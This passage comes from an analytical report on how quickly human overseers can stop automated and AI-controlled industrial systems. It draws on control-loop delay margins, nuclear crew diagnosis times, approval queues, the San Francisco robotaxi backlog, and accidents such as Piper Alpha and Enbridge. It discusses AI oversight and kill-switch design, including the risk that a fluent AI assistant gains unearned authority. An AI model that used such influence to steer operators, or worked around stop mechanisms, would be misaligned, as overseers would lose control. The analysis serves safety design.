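AI could make this worse in two ways, though none of these studies tested either. An optimiser that saves energy by running the process closer to a limit uses up part of the reserve before anything has gone wrong. Engineers also calculate these times for failures they have thought of, such as a stopped pump or a closed valve, but a learned controller might reach a dangerous state through a combination of small moves that nobody simulated.

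### Why stopping a process does not undo the damage

Above its design temperature, the old steam pipe loses strength and its metal can slowly deform. Closing the valve stops the heating, but PTQ reports that after prolonged overheating the damage to the pipe and its supports may be irreversible, and the pipe may eventually leak or break.

The accident at the Buncefield oil depot in England, which Akintoye and Harrow cite, was more sudden. A level sensor on a fuel tank failed, so the operator got no alarm, and a separate safety switch failed to stop the incoming flow. The tank overflowed and an explosion followed. Stopping the flow after the spill would not have reversed it.

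Undoing a change in a plant, unlike restoring an earlier copy of a file, means moving material or heat back, which may take hours. Some damage, such as a burst vessel, can't be undone by a control command at all. Many ordinary control actions, such as the ENEOS operators' valve adjustments, can be reversed without harm if the process hasn't passed a limit in the meantime.

Processes also keep going after a shutdown begins. The contents of a hot reactor can keep reacting after the feed valve is shut, and a large vessel cools slowly. The last useful moment to act can therefore come well before the hazardous event, while the readings still look acceptable.

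### Why a person cannot approve every correction in a fast loop

In the cases so far, a person has had to act only once, to stop something. Prior approval is more demanding because every correction has to wait for a person. In a fast control loop, that delay can cause trouble even if the person approves the right correction every time.

Suppose the temperature in a vessel is swinging up and down, and a controller cools the vessel when it is too hot and heats it when it is too cold. If each correction arrives half a cycle late, the cooling comes when the vessel is already cold and the heating comes when it is already hot. If these late corrections are strong enough, the swings grow until the process hits a limit.

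A pilot can run into the same problem. In October 1977 a prototype Space Shuttle was coming in to land too fast. Its pilot overcorrected, and the craft began to swing in roll and pitch before landing safely. Engineers found a 270-millisecond delay in the flight control system.

Control engineers calculate how much extra delay a loop can take from two quantities. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which a swing comes back around the loop at its original size. In a typical loop slower swings come back larger and faster ones come back smaller, so the crossover frequency is a rough measure of how quickly the loop works. The phase margin is how much further the correction could lag at that frequency before it reinforced the swing instead of opposing it. Engineers express it as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. The course notes *Stability margins* explain both terms, and *Delay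 and delay margin*, from the same course, combines them:

delay margin = phase margin in radians ÷ crossover frequency in radians per second

The formula holds because a delay of τ seconds makes the correction to an oscillation at ω radians per second lag by a further ωτ radians. The loop becomes unstable once this added lag exceeds the phase margin.

O'Reilly's *Process Control* recommends a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. At a crossover frequency of 0.1 radians per second, a full cycle lasts 63 seconds. Sixty degrees is a sixth of that, so a loop with this margin tolerates about 10 seconds of extra delay. If a person needed 15 seconds to check each correction, the loop would become unstable.

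A person can take part in a slower loop. With the same phase margin, a loop that waited 330 seconds for each approval would need a cycle of at least 33 minutes at crossover. Some temperatures and levels change that slowly.

Engineers could also slow a loop down to give a person time to approve its actions. In one exercise in *Delay and delay margin*, making the controller's corrections ten times stronger cuts the tolerable delay from about 3.5 seconds to 0.3, and weakening them lengthens it. But weaker corrections deal with disturbances more slowly, which uses up some of the time gained for human approval. In *Adaptive Control* (2024), a typical target for a robust design is a delay margin of at least one sampling period. A loop that samples once a second and only just meets that target can tolerate about one second of added delay.

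Slowing the controller does not solve the problem for an unstable process, which moves away from its target unless something keeps correcting it. This can happen in a reactor where heat speeds up the reaction that produces it. Middleton and Miller (2007) proved in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* that a process with this kind of runaway growth has a maximum delay that linear controllers with fixed settings can tolerate. Controllers whose settings vary over time can, in theory, tolerate longer delays. A stable process has no such maximum, because it stays stable even if the controller does nothing.

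The formula assumes a linear loop and a constant delay. Human delays vary, and a skilled operator can sometimes anticipate a swing, so the 10 seconds is only a guide. A person can also set the loop's target and limits, or switch it off, without having to relay each sensor reading to the valve. The delay in switching it off counts against the intervention window, not the delay margin. But a person who keeps adjusting the target in response to the readings creates a second, slower loop with its own delay margin.

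## How long operators take to notice and understand

Before anyone can switch a controller off, they have to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is. Researchers have measured how long this takes most thoroughly in nuclear control rooms. In the simulator studies below, the average crew took between 5 and 21 minutes to diagnose an emergency, depending on the fault, and the slowest crew took 40 minutes. These plants used conventional automation, without AI.

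### From alarm to diagnosis

Nuclear crews practise for emergencies such as a steam generator tube rupture. A tube breaks inside one of the large heat exchangers that make steam, and radioactive water from the reactor leaks into the steam system. The crew has to find the leaking steam generator and isolate it before it overfills.

The first cue is a radiation alarm or an automatic shutdown of the reactor, and both are hard to miss. Understanding takes longer, because many different faults can shut down a reactor. *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (Jung, 2024) describes the procedure at a Korean plant. The crew first works through nine steps to check the plant's safety functions, including whether reactor power is falling and whether the electrical supply is intact. It then follows a flowchart to a diagnosis, which determines the recovery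 procedure. If the crew can't settle on a single fault, it uses a more general procedure.

### How long crews took

*Extracting Human Reliability Information from Data Collected at Different Simulators* (Massaiu, 2014) combined data from three experiments involving 23 licensed crews from four plants in two countries. Some crews faced a simple tube rupture. In a harder version, a steam pipe broke at the same time and the radiation readings that would have revealed the leak were missing. The US runs included a simple rupture and one with several leaks. Times are in minutes and seconds from the rupture.

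| Scenario | Runs | Mean time to diagnosis | Slowest | Mean time to isolation | Slowest | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rupture | 14 | 10:15 | 16:08 | 15:32 | 21:29 | 20:00 |
| Rupture with complications | 14 | 20:46 | 40:32 | 26:54 | 45:27 | 25:00 |
| US crews, mixed | 8 | 12:58 | 18:12 | 21:13 | 33:42 | Not stated |

The complications added ten and a half minutes to the average diagnosis but less than a minute to the work that followed. One working radiation reading might have saved these crews several minutes, while faster valves would have saved them very little time.

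Engineers often estimate such times instead of measuring them, and the estimates can be poor. An international study summarised by the NRC compared analysts' predictions with what crews did at Halden, a research simulator in Norway that produced much of Massaiu's data. One team of analysts thought crews might take up to 11 minutes to shut down the reactor after a simple rupture, but the average crew took 2 minutes 23 seconds. For the complicated rupture, another team expected a diagnosis within 9 to 12 minutes, about half the time crews took on average.

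Jung's study covered 105 training runs by 12 crews. Diagnosis took an average of 320 seconds when the plant lost all its feedwater, which has obvious symptoms, and 625 seconds, based on only four runs, when steam escaped too fast and a safety system had also failed. Crews made the wrong diagnosis 11 times and took too long four times, always in the three types of emergency that included complicated versions. Instructors stepped in when a crew ran over time, so these counts don't show how often a crew would eventually have failed. A crew can also finish in time with the wrong diagnosis. It then follows the wrong recovery procedure, so the total latency should also include the time it needs to discover the mistake.

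All these crews were in a simulator, where they expected something to go wrong. *Response times of nuclear power plant operations* (Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky, 1982) compared simulator results with records from real plants. In its preliminary data, experienced operators generally responded faster in the simulator, and their times varied less.

### Why the slowest crews matter more than the average

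In the simple rupture, the average crew isolated the leak four and a half minutes before the time limit, but the slowest was a minute and a half late. In the complicated version, even the average crew was two minutes late, and the slowest was more than 20 minutes late. The slowest times matter because a plant has to rely on whichever crew is on shift. The spread between crews would be just as wide under different time limits, though some analysts considered the ones used arbitrary.

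A slow start can also shorten the time left for later steps. Massaiu reports 29 runs in which a plant lost all its feedwater and the crew had to shut down the reactor by hand. The fastest crews then had about 90 minutes to set up emergency cooling before the core suffered damage. A crew that took 51 seconds to shut down the reactor had less than 30 minutes. An engineer who calculates the window for a prompt crew but the latency for a slow one would therefore overestimate the margin.

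Small studies provide little evidence about rare delays. Even if all 14 crews had isolated the leak in time, the true chance of being late could still have been as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the chance was below 0.1%, the target Sherry and Bashatah propose, a plant would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. No plant is likely to run that many drills of one emergency, so designers need to either allow operators a generous margin of time or find a way to do without them.

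### The nuclear industry's 30 minutes

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, says in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that safety systems should start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. They should also be able to keep the plant safe for about that long without human help.

The designer may count on an operator's action only 30 minutes after the control room receives an indication that the safety system is needed, or later if the operators need longer to diagnose the fault and plan a response. The operators must then finish the action while the safety system can still do its job. If closing a set of valves takes 10 minutes, for example, the design has to allow at least 40. The average Halden crew would have diagnosed the complicated tube rupture well within the half hour, but the slowest crew would not.

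ONR's reason for the 30 minutes is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they are stressed and face many alarms without yet knowing what has happened. A fixed period also forces designers to install large enough automatic systems. ONR says it did not derive the figure from an analysis of how long operators need.

Operators may still act during the 30 minutes. They can start a safety system early or try to restore one that has failed. But the design should stop them from switching off a safety system that is responding correctly while the signal calling for it persists, so the system's response is in effect approved in advance.

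The rule has exceptions. An older plant may rely on earlier operator action if its owner can justify this and show why automation isn't reasonably practicable. A crane driver may also count as a safeguard sooner, because the driver is already paying attention, the faults are few and clear, and the right response is always to stop. Someone overseeing an AI controller usually has none of these advantages.

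European regulators use the same 30 minutes but count from the fault. International Atomic Energy Agency guidance, quoted by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives 30 minutes as an example for control-room actions and 60 minutes for work elsewhere in the plant.

The 1984 edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, set criteria for determining minimum response times. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to identify actions with a time limit and how to calculate, validate, track and document the time they require.

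The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also considered imposing its own time criterion, which could have required plants to automate some actions. Oak Ridge National Laboratory gathered data for such criteria by putting 24 groups of operators through ten simulator exercises. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, the staff assumed in 1982 that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. They estimated that the change would cost $72 million across 143 plants. The NRC closed the matter in 2000 without new requirements because it concluded that better training, plant-specific simulators, improved emergency procedures and a risk review of every plant had dealt with the concern.

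### When a chemical plant may count on an operator

Chemical plants often assess their safeguards one layer at a time, and an operator's response to an alarm can count as a layer. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) draws on industry guidelines to set out the conditions. The response must be independent of whatever caused the problem, so a plant cannot rely on an operator to correct their own mistake. Operators need written guidance and regular practice, and the plant must show that they succeed at least nine times in ten.

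They also have to be fast enough:

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < maximum allowable response time

The limit runs from the moment the measurement reaches the alarm setting to the point of no return. Bridges allows five minutes for the decision if the alarm is clear and the process simple, and ten if the process is complex. The limit should be more than five minutes for a problem that operators can handle from the control room and more than ten for one that requires them to go into the plant. In either case, it should be no more than half the process safety time. The refinery's steam alarm, with its five minutes, would also fail this test.

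Operators are more likely to reach a correct diagnosis when they have more time, but their chances improve slowly. Bridges cites older nuclear estimates in which a worker has a 90% chance of the right diagnosis with 10 minutes available and 99% with 40.

Under *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), an alarm that a plant relies on to prevent a major accident needs more documentation, training and testing than other alarms. If the plant claims that the operator's response to the alarm cuts the risk by more than a factor of ten, the whole arrangement, including the operator, has to meet the standard for safety instrumented systems.

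Two of these conditions would be hard to meet with an AI controller. An alarm generated by the software that runs the process is not independent of that software. Bridges also excludes faults that operators have never seen before, and a learned controller could cause such a fault. The plant could not then count the operator as a safeguard at all.

### What supervising automation does to people

The crews in these studies knew their plants well and practised often, but automation can weaken both advantages. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But operators who rarely control the process by hand get worse at it, so they may be out of practice when the plant behaves strangely and they have to take over.

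Bainbridge pointed out that operators need time to build a picture of what a process is doing. Those who controlled plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has only been monitoring may have to build that picture after the alarm has sounded.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, an early kind of AI, which then failed. People who had relied on more automation understood the situation less well, which was associated with slower decisions after the failure. They could still take in the basic facts but were worse at working out what those facts meant. This loss of understanding was smaller when people stayed involved in the decisions. The experiment supports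 Bainbridge's mechanism, but the task was far simpler than running a plant, so engineers can't use the results to calculate how many seconds to add for this effect.

Over-trust can delay the first step, noticing. An operator who believes the automation is right has less reason to check it and may explain away an early sign of trouble. Over-trust is hard to distinguish from justified trust. At ENEOS, for example, anyone who checked the AI closely would have found nothing wrong in four years.

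Practice can slow the loss of skill, but it takes time. Bridges gives the example of a nuclear plant where each operator spends about 60 hours a year, or 3% of working time, demonstrating responses to critical alarms. Bainbridge also found it ironic that the most reliable automation may need the largest investment in training.

### Alarm floods

An operator in a real disturbance seldom gets just one alarm. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. Guidelines from EEMUA, a British engineering association, describe fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset as manageable and more than 20 as hard to cope with, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*

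The same article describes experiments at Louisiana State University that tested these limits. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) reports the main one, in which 25 pipeline and refinery operators ran a simulated pipeline for an hour at a time. When 15 alarms arrived every ten minutes, the operators spent an average of 19 seconds on each. When 30 arrived, they spent almost 26 seconds on each and a queue began to form, because an operator working at that speed handles only about 23 alarms in ten minutes and falls another seven behind.

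The operators coped by leaving low-priority alarms until later, which works only if someone has set the priorities correctly. They also had no other duties, so the limits in practice are probably lower. An earlier British government study found that the average monthly peak was 31 to 50 alarms per ten minutes at 95% of the control desks it covered.

Experience helped only when alarms were frequent. At 10 alarms per ten minutes, engineering students did about as well as the professionals, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. A decline in operators' skills might therefore go unnoticed when alarms are few.

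AI advice could help by picking out the fault behind the alarms. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups. The first group had a basic alarm display, the second had one that filtered out less important alarms, and the third also had procedures on screen. The fourth had everything the third had, plus an AI assistant that detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

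In two simpler faults, the group with the assistant reacted and recovered faster than the group that had the same tools but no assistant. In the third scenario, participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during an alarm flood. The assistant made no clear difference to the outcome, although people using it acknowledged more alarms. The filtered display did seem to help, since fewer people who used it let the reactor get too hot than in the basic group.

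Each group had only about 20 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from the AI. It also compared the first two groups on about 30 measures, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Still, the evidence that AI speeds up diagnosis is weakest in the conditions where operators most need help.

### Queues of approval requests

Under prior approval, requests from AI agents can pile up like alarms. Suppose one operator can handle 30 requests an hour, or one every two minutes on average. The average time from a request's arrival to its approval or rejection is

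average time = 1 ÷ (requests handled per hour − requests arriving per hour)

At 6 requests an hour, a request takes 2.5 minutes and hardly waits at all. At 27 requests an hour, it takes 20 minutes.

| Requests arriving per hour | Average time to clear | One request in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 15 | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 24 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
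| 27 | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| 29 | 1 hour | 3 hours |

The queue grows without limit if requests arrive faster than 30 an hour. Nine agents that each made three requests an hour would produce a 20-minute delay, and with eleven agents the operator could never catch up.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that handling times vary randomly, with many short ones and a few long ones, and that the operator takes requests in order and has no other work. Less variation would shorten the queue. If every request took exactly two minutes, the average at 27 an hour would be 11 minutes instead of 20. If handling times still varied, adding a second operator who shared the same queue would cut the average from 20 minutes to about 2.5.

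During a disturbance, requests no longer arrive independently, because one event prompts many agents to ask at once. If 60 requests arrived in an hour, about 30 would still be waiting at the end of it, and the last of those would wait about another hour. Even if arrivals then fell back to 6 an hour, the operator would need another 75 minutes to clear the backlog. By then, many of the requests would concern conditions that no longer existed.

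The operator can always shorten the queue by checking less carefully, and this would look like an improvement on a screen that shows only approvals and response times.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

Such a queue formed outside industry on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's AI-controlled driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some replies came late enough to add to the congestion.

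According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator, some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests from the cars rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the queue. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

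SFCTA also reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

Waymo would not tell the city how many remote staff it has per car, so outsiders cannot calculate how close the system was to its limit beforehand. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. This fits Khan's claim that slow governance goes unnoticed until a disturbance. Waiting for an answer was reasonable for one car at one junction, but many cars waiting at once blocked streets.

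Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also now tell its cars that an area has lost power, so they ask for confirmation less often.

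## Who may order a stop, and how long the stop takes

An operator who has worked out what is wrong may still lack the physical means to stop the system, such as a valve that closes or a button within reach. The operator may also lack the authority, which comes from a rule or a supervisor. Even an operator with both may be unwilling, because the losses from a stop, such as lost production or customers without power, are certain, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never happen.

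Three accidents show how these problems combine. None involved AI, but in each one somebody had to stop equipment that would otherwise have kept running, as a person overseeing an AI controller may have to.

| Accident | Clock starts | Stop needed by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | 22:00, first explosion | 22:20, first gas pipeline burst | Two neighbouring platforms began to stop their oil at about 22:40 and 23:00 |
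| Enbridge pipeline, 2010, first restart | 4:04 am, pumps started | 4:14 am, under a ten-minute rule | Pumps stopped at 5:03 am |
| Enbridge pipeline, 2010, second restart | 7:20 am, pumps started | 7:30 am, under the same rule | Pumps stopped at 7:52 am |
| North American blackout, 2003 | 3:05 pm, first key line failed | 4:06 pm at the latest, start of the cascade | Nobody disconnected customers to relieve the lines |

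### Piper Alpha: neighbours waited for orders

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. An explosion on 6 July 1988 started fires that destroyed it, and 167 people died. Its oil travelled ashore through a pipeline that also carried oil from two other platforms, Tartan and Claymore.

Piper Alpha's control-room operator pressed the emergency stop straight after the explosion, without asking anyone. But the shutdown valve on the oil export line appears not to have closed tightly, according to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha*, which draws on Lord Cullen's public inquiry. While the Tartan and Claymore platforms kept pumping, their oil could flow back onto Piper Alpha. It fed a fire that heated a high-pressure gas pipeline until the pipeline burst at about 22:20, after which nobody could have saved the platform.

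Macleod and Richardson conclude that stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference, but that releasing the pressure in the gas pipelines almost certainly would not have, because the other platforms could not burn off enough gas in the time available. The managers of Tartan and Claymore had the means to stop the oil in time.

The explosion had cut communications with Piper, and the two managers learned of the fire only shortly before 22:20. Both decided to wait for orders from Aberdeen. Measured from the explosion, the latency was about 40 minutes on Tartan and 60 on Claymore. The window was 20 minutes, so the margins were −20 and −40 minutes. Most of the window had passed before either manager knew about the fire, so prompt permission alone might not have prevented the first burst. A standing instruction to stop pumping whenever contact with Piper was lost could have worked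 sooner, but it would also have required a stop for every radio fault.

Men on Piper were also waiting for orders, and at least 81 were sheltering in the accommodation block when it slid into the sea. Hansard (1990) records Cullen's conclusion that significantly fewer of those in the accommodation might have died if they had received instructions.

The operator, Occidental, had earlier decided against a shutdown for maintenance. Steve Rae, a survivor, told a workshop of the US National Academies that the platform normally shut down for three to six weeks in summer so that crews could test its safety valves. Rae said that in 1988 Occidental would not consider a shutdown because demand for oil and the cash it brought in were too high. Crews did the work while the platform kept producing, and the inquiry concluded that the first explosion probably came from a leak where they had removed one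 of those valves. This is one person's account of Occidental's motives, but it shows that reluctance to stop can create a hazard weeks before an emergency.

### Enbridge: a ten-minute rule that staff could extend

On 25 July 2010, a crude oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge broke near Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 pm, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Staff at the control centre in Edmonton did not realise it had broken for more than 17 hours. They restarted the line twice and pumped about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the oil that escaped, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time the board reported.

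These operators had the means to stop the flow, and the NTSB found that they could do so on their own decision without fear of repercussions. A company rule also required them to stop after ten minutes if they could not resolve an alarm. Enbridge had introduced the rule after a 1991 accident in Minnesota, reasoning that limiting pumping into a broken pipe to ten minutes would keep the spill controllable.

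Such a rule can work even when nobody understands the problem, so it is useful when diagnosis is slow. At Enbridge, however, staff believed they understood the problem. They attributed the alarms to column separation, a pocket of vapour that can form in the pipe when a line starts or stops. The usual remedy was to pump in more oil. When the operator reported still having almost no pressure beyond Marshall, a shift lead and the analyst responsible for leak alarms said to keep going.

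Another operator pointed out a draft procedure, not approved by the company, that allowed ten minutes beyond the time needed to refill the line. A shift lead estimated that refilling would take 20 minutes, so even the draft would have allowed only about 30. The pumps ran for 59 minutes. While they ran, the operator told a colleague at the receiving terminal that the line either had drained or was leaking.

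Before the second restart, a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor. The supervisor was formally in charge but deferred to the analyst, who said the leak alarms were false. A supervisor had just approved a third restart when a gas company worker phoned at 11:17 am to report oil on the ground. Enbridge began closing valves remotely less than five minutes later.

If staff had kept each restart to ten minutes, and the oil had flowed at an even rate, they would have pumped about 150,000 gallons into the broken pipe instead of 683,000. The figure would probably have been lower, because they started larger pumps as they went on. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. Each exception presumably seemed reasonable, because vapour pockets were much more common than ruptures.

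The case is a warning about time limits on AI systems. If a system's operators can extend the limit whenever they have a plausible explanation, the limit will fail when that explanation is wrong.

### The 2003 blackout: the price of cutting off customers

FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, lost one high-voltage line at 3:05 pm on 14 August 2003 and two more by 3:41, which left the remaining lines carrying more power. At 4:06 the failures became a cascade. It spread from the Akron area across much of the north-eastern United States and into Canada within seven minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

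Here a "stop" would have meant load shedding, in which a utility deliberately disconnects some customers to reduce the power on its lines. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that the blackout could have been prevented. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that FirstEnergy would have had to disconnect part of its system around Cleveland. It would have needed to shed at least 1,500 megawatts, and investigators thought even that might have been too late by about 3:46, when staff were beginning to see the danger.

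The main failure was that staff did not notice and understand the danger earlier, partly because their alarm software had failed. Investigators cannot know whether a better-informed operator would have acted. The operator would have had to black out part of a city to prevent a disaster that had not begun, and if that had worked, the public would have seen only the local blackout. Anyone who has to shut down an AI-controlled plant on early signs of trouble faces the same difficulty.

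Power industry rules also gave a utility 30 minutes to return its system to a safe condition after losing a line. FirstEnergy's deadline after the 3:05 failure was 3:35, before the third line went out. The rule was voluntary, and FirstEnergy missed the deadline. The task force's first recommendation was mandatory rules with substantial penalties.

### Remedies for slow authority

The simplest remedy is to name people who may stop the system without asking, which Khan calls "kill authority". It is fast when people use it, as Piper's control-room operator did. But Enbridge's operators had the same power and did not use it, and some ENEOS operators phoned for permission they already had.

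In practice, authority can pass to whoever sounds most certain. The NTSB compares the Enbridge supervisor with an airline captain in Detroit in 1990 who left ground navigation to the first officer. The first officer steered onto an active runway, where another aircraft hit theirs. At Enbridge, the analyst's job was to say whether an alarm was valid, but the analyst also supplied the explanation and the plan. An AI assistant that explains alarms fluently could gain the same influence without anyone giving it authority.

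Enbridge had trained its operators mainly as individuals, with instructors playing their colleagues. The NTSB recommended that the whole control-room team practise emergencies together twice a year, and that regulators require team training like that of airline crews. Such drills would let junior operators practise overruling a confident expert, which they can't learn just by being given the authority in writing.

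A second remedy is protection from blame, which helps operators who suspect trouble but are afraid to act. The task force recommended shielding operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. Enbridge's assurance that nobody would suffer for stopping a pipeline was not enough by itself, though fear of punishment does not seem to have been the main obstacle there. Protection does little for an operator who believes everything is normal.

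It is easier to defend a stop if the company has worked out beforehand how sure its staff need to be. A stop is worthwhile on average when

chance that the danger is real > cost of the stop ÷ harm the stop would avoid

Suppose that stopping the Enbridge line unnecessarily would have cost $1 million (an invented figure) and that stopping it promptly would have avoided half of the $767 million clean-up cost. A 0.3% chance of a rupture would then have justified the stop. An operator who will have to explain the lost million is likely to want far stronger evidence before stopping the line.

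The third remedy is to make stopping the default when a time limit expires. Enbridge and the power industry both tried this, but relied on people to enforce the limit on themselves. A timer can enforce the limit instead, as in the refinery's steam plant. For a slower process, the system could stop at the limit unless a named person outside the team running it grants one extension.

That person would need evidence to check. At Enbridge, operators could have checked the terrain and the alarm history. The ground around Marshall was nearly flat, which made a vapour pocket unlikely, and leak alarms on that line had been rare. The NTSB found that operators checked neither before accepting the analyst's explanation. The company's procedures did not require them to rule out a leak first, although a leak was far more serious than a vapour pocket.

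Automatic time limits also cause unnecessary stops, and if these are frequent and expensive, staff will look for ways around the timer. A company can't learn from accident reports how often any of these remedies succeeds, because investigators study failures to stop in time, and a prompt stop that prevents an accident may leave nothing to investigate.

### San Bruno: the time needed to close a valve

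A stop takes time to carry out even after someone with authority orders it. On 9 September 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric natural gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people. The pipe broke at 6:11 pm, and gas kept feeding the fire until workers closed the last of the valves around the break at 7:46 pm, 95 minutes later. Control room operators could not close the nearest valves remotely, so mechanics had to drive to them and close them by hand.

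The valves and poor organisation both contributed to the delay. The NTSB found that the company's control centre had no command structure for the emergency and that staff roles were poorly defined. With remote valves, nobody would have had to drive to them, but somebody would still have had to decide to close them.

In 2022, the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration introduced a rule requiring companies to install valves that close automatically or by remote control, or an equivalent, on most large new pipelines and on long sections that they replace. Companies must close these valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. The rule does not require such valves on all existing pipelines.

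The 30 minutes start when the company identifies the rupture, not when the pipe breaks. Enbridge's valves began to close within five minutes of the phone call, so its response would have looked quick by this measure, even though oil had been escaping for 17 hours. A limit that starts at identification shortens the last part of governance latency but sets no limit on the earlier parts.

The distance between valves matters as well as their speed, because the pipe's contents between closed valves can still escape. Enbridge's planned shutdown had isolated a 75-mile stretch that included the break. After the phone call, its staff closed valves only 2.95 miles apart. A pipe of that width holds roughly 190,000 gallons a mile, so the longer stretch could contain about 14 million gallons and the shorter one about 550,000. The slope of the land usually keeps much of that from draining out.

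Valves can also fail to move or to seal. HSE guidance on control systems says actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip. It recommends designs that go to the safe position when they lose power, such as a valve that a spring closes unless air pressure holds it open. It also warns against assuming that a valve designed to regulate flow can shut it off completely.

### Three ways to stop a machine

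For machinery such as presses, conveyors and robots, the international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off immediately | A small saw coasts to rest | Heavy parts may keep moving, or a load may fall |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | A robot arm slows along its path before its motors lose power | The controls have to work until the machine stops |
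| 2 | The machine brakes under power, and the power stays on | A robot arm pauses and holds a part in place | The machine could start moving again |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, since category 2 leaves the machine with power.

A category 0 stop removes power fastest but does not always stop the movement fastest. Suppose a heavy rotor turning at 3,000 revolutions a minute slows by 50 revolutions a minute every second when it coasts. A category 0 stop therefore takes a minute. If the motor can slow the rotor six times as quickly, a category 1 stop takes ten seconds. Engineers therefore have to measure the time until the machine is at rest.

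Operators need a similar choice between pausing a software agent and cutting off all its access. *Securing agentic AI in OT and critical infrastructure*, an article by the IT services company Atos, recommends being able to revoke an agent's passwords, block its network connections and halt the programs it is using. It also argues that a kill switch should not depend on the pathway it is meant to control, because a fault or an intruder could then disable both.

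The article contains no data, but the principle agrees with HSE's older advice on trips. HSE says a trip signal can normally act directly on the switch that powers a motor. It urges caution about sending the signal through programmable motor controls, which can fail in ways engineers can't readily predict. Likewise, an operator's command to stop an AI controller should not have to pass through the AI.

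### Why switching off the controller may not make the process safe

If an operator shuts down an AI program that has been adjusting a cooling valve, the valve may stay where the program left it. The shutdown prevents further bad decisions, but the reactor may keep heating up.

HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting the power or closing off part of the plant, from active protection, which has to keep operating. A reaction that gives off heat may need cooling, stirring or a chemical that slows it down. Losing any one of these can start a runaway reaction. If the stirrer loses its blades, for example, the mixture passes less heat to the cooling system and may get hotter even with the cooling pump running.

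Nuclear reactors need active protection too, because their fuel continues to produce heat after the nuclear reaction stops and must be cooled. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami then knocked out most of the power for cooling, and three reactor cores melted.

Sometimes the suddenness of the stop is the danger. A lifting magnet that loses power drops its load. In a long pipeline, a valve that closes too fast sends a pressure wave back through the liquid. The rise in pressure is approximately

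pressure rise = density of the liquid × speed of the wave × drop in flow speed

In a pipe where pressure waves travel at 1,200 metres a second, abruptly stopping water that is flowing at 1.5 metres a second raises the pressure by about 18 bar, which could burst a weak pipe. The pressure rises by the full amount if the valve closes before a wave can travel to the far end of the pipe and back. That round trip takes about 17 seconds in a 10-kilometre pipe, so a safe closure has to take longer than that, usually several times longer, even if the valve can close faster.

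Even a planned stop changes the pressure in a pipeline, which can expose a weakness that steady running has not. The Enbridge pipe broke about 45 seconds after an operator raised the holding pressure at a valve downstream. The highest pressure recorded at the nearest pumping station was 486 pounds per square inch, well below the permitted 624, and the NTSB blamed cracks and corrosion for the rupture.

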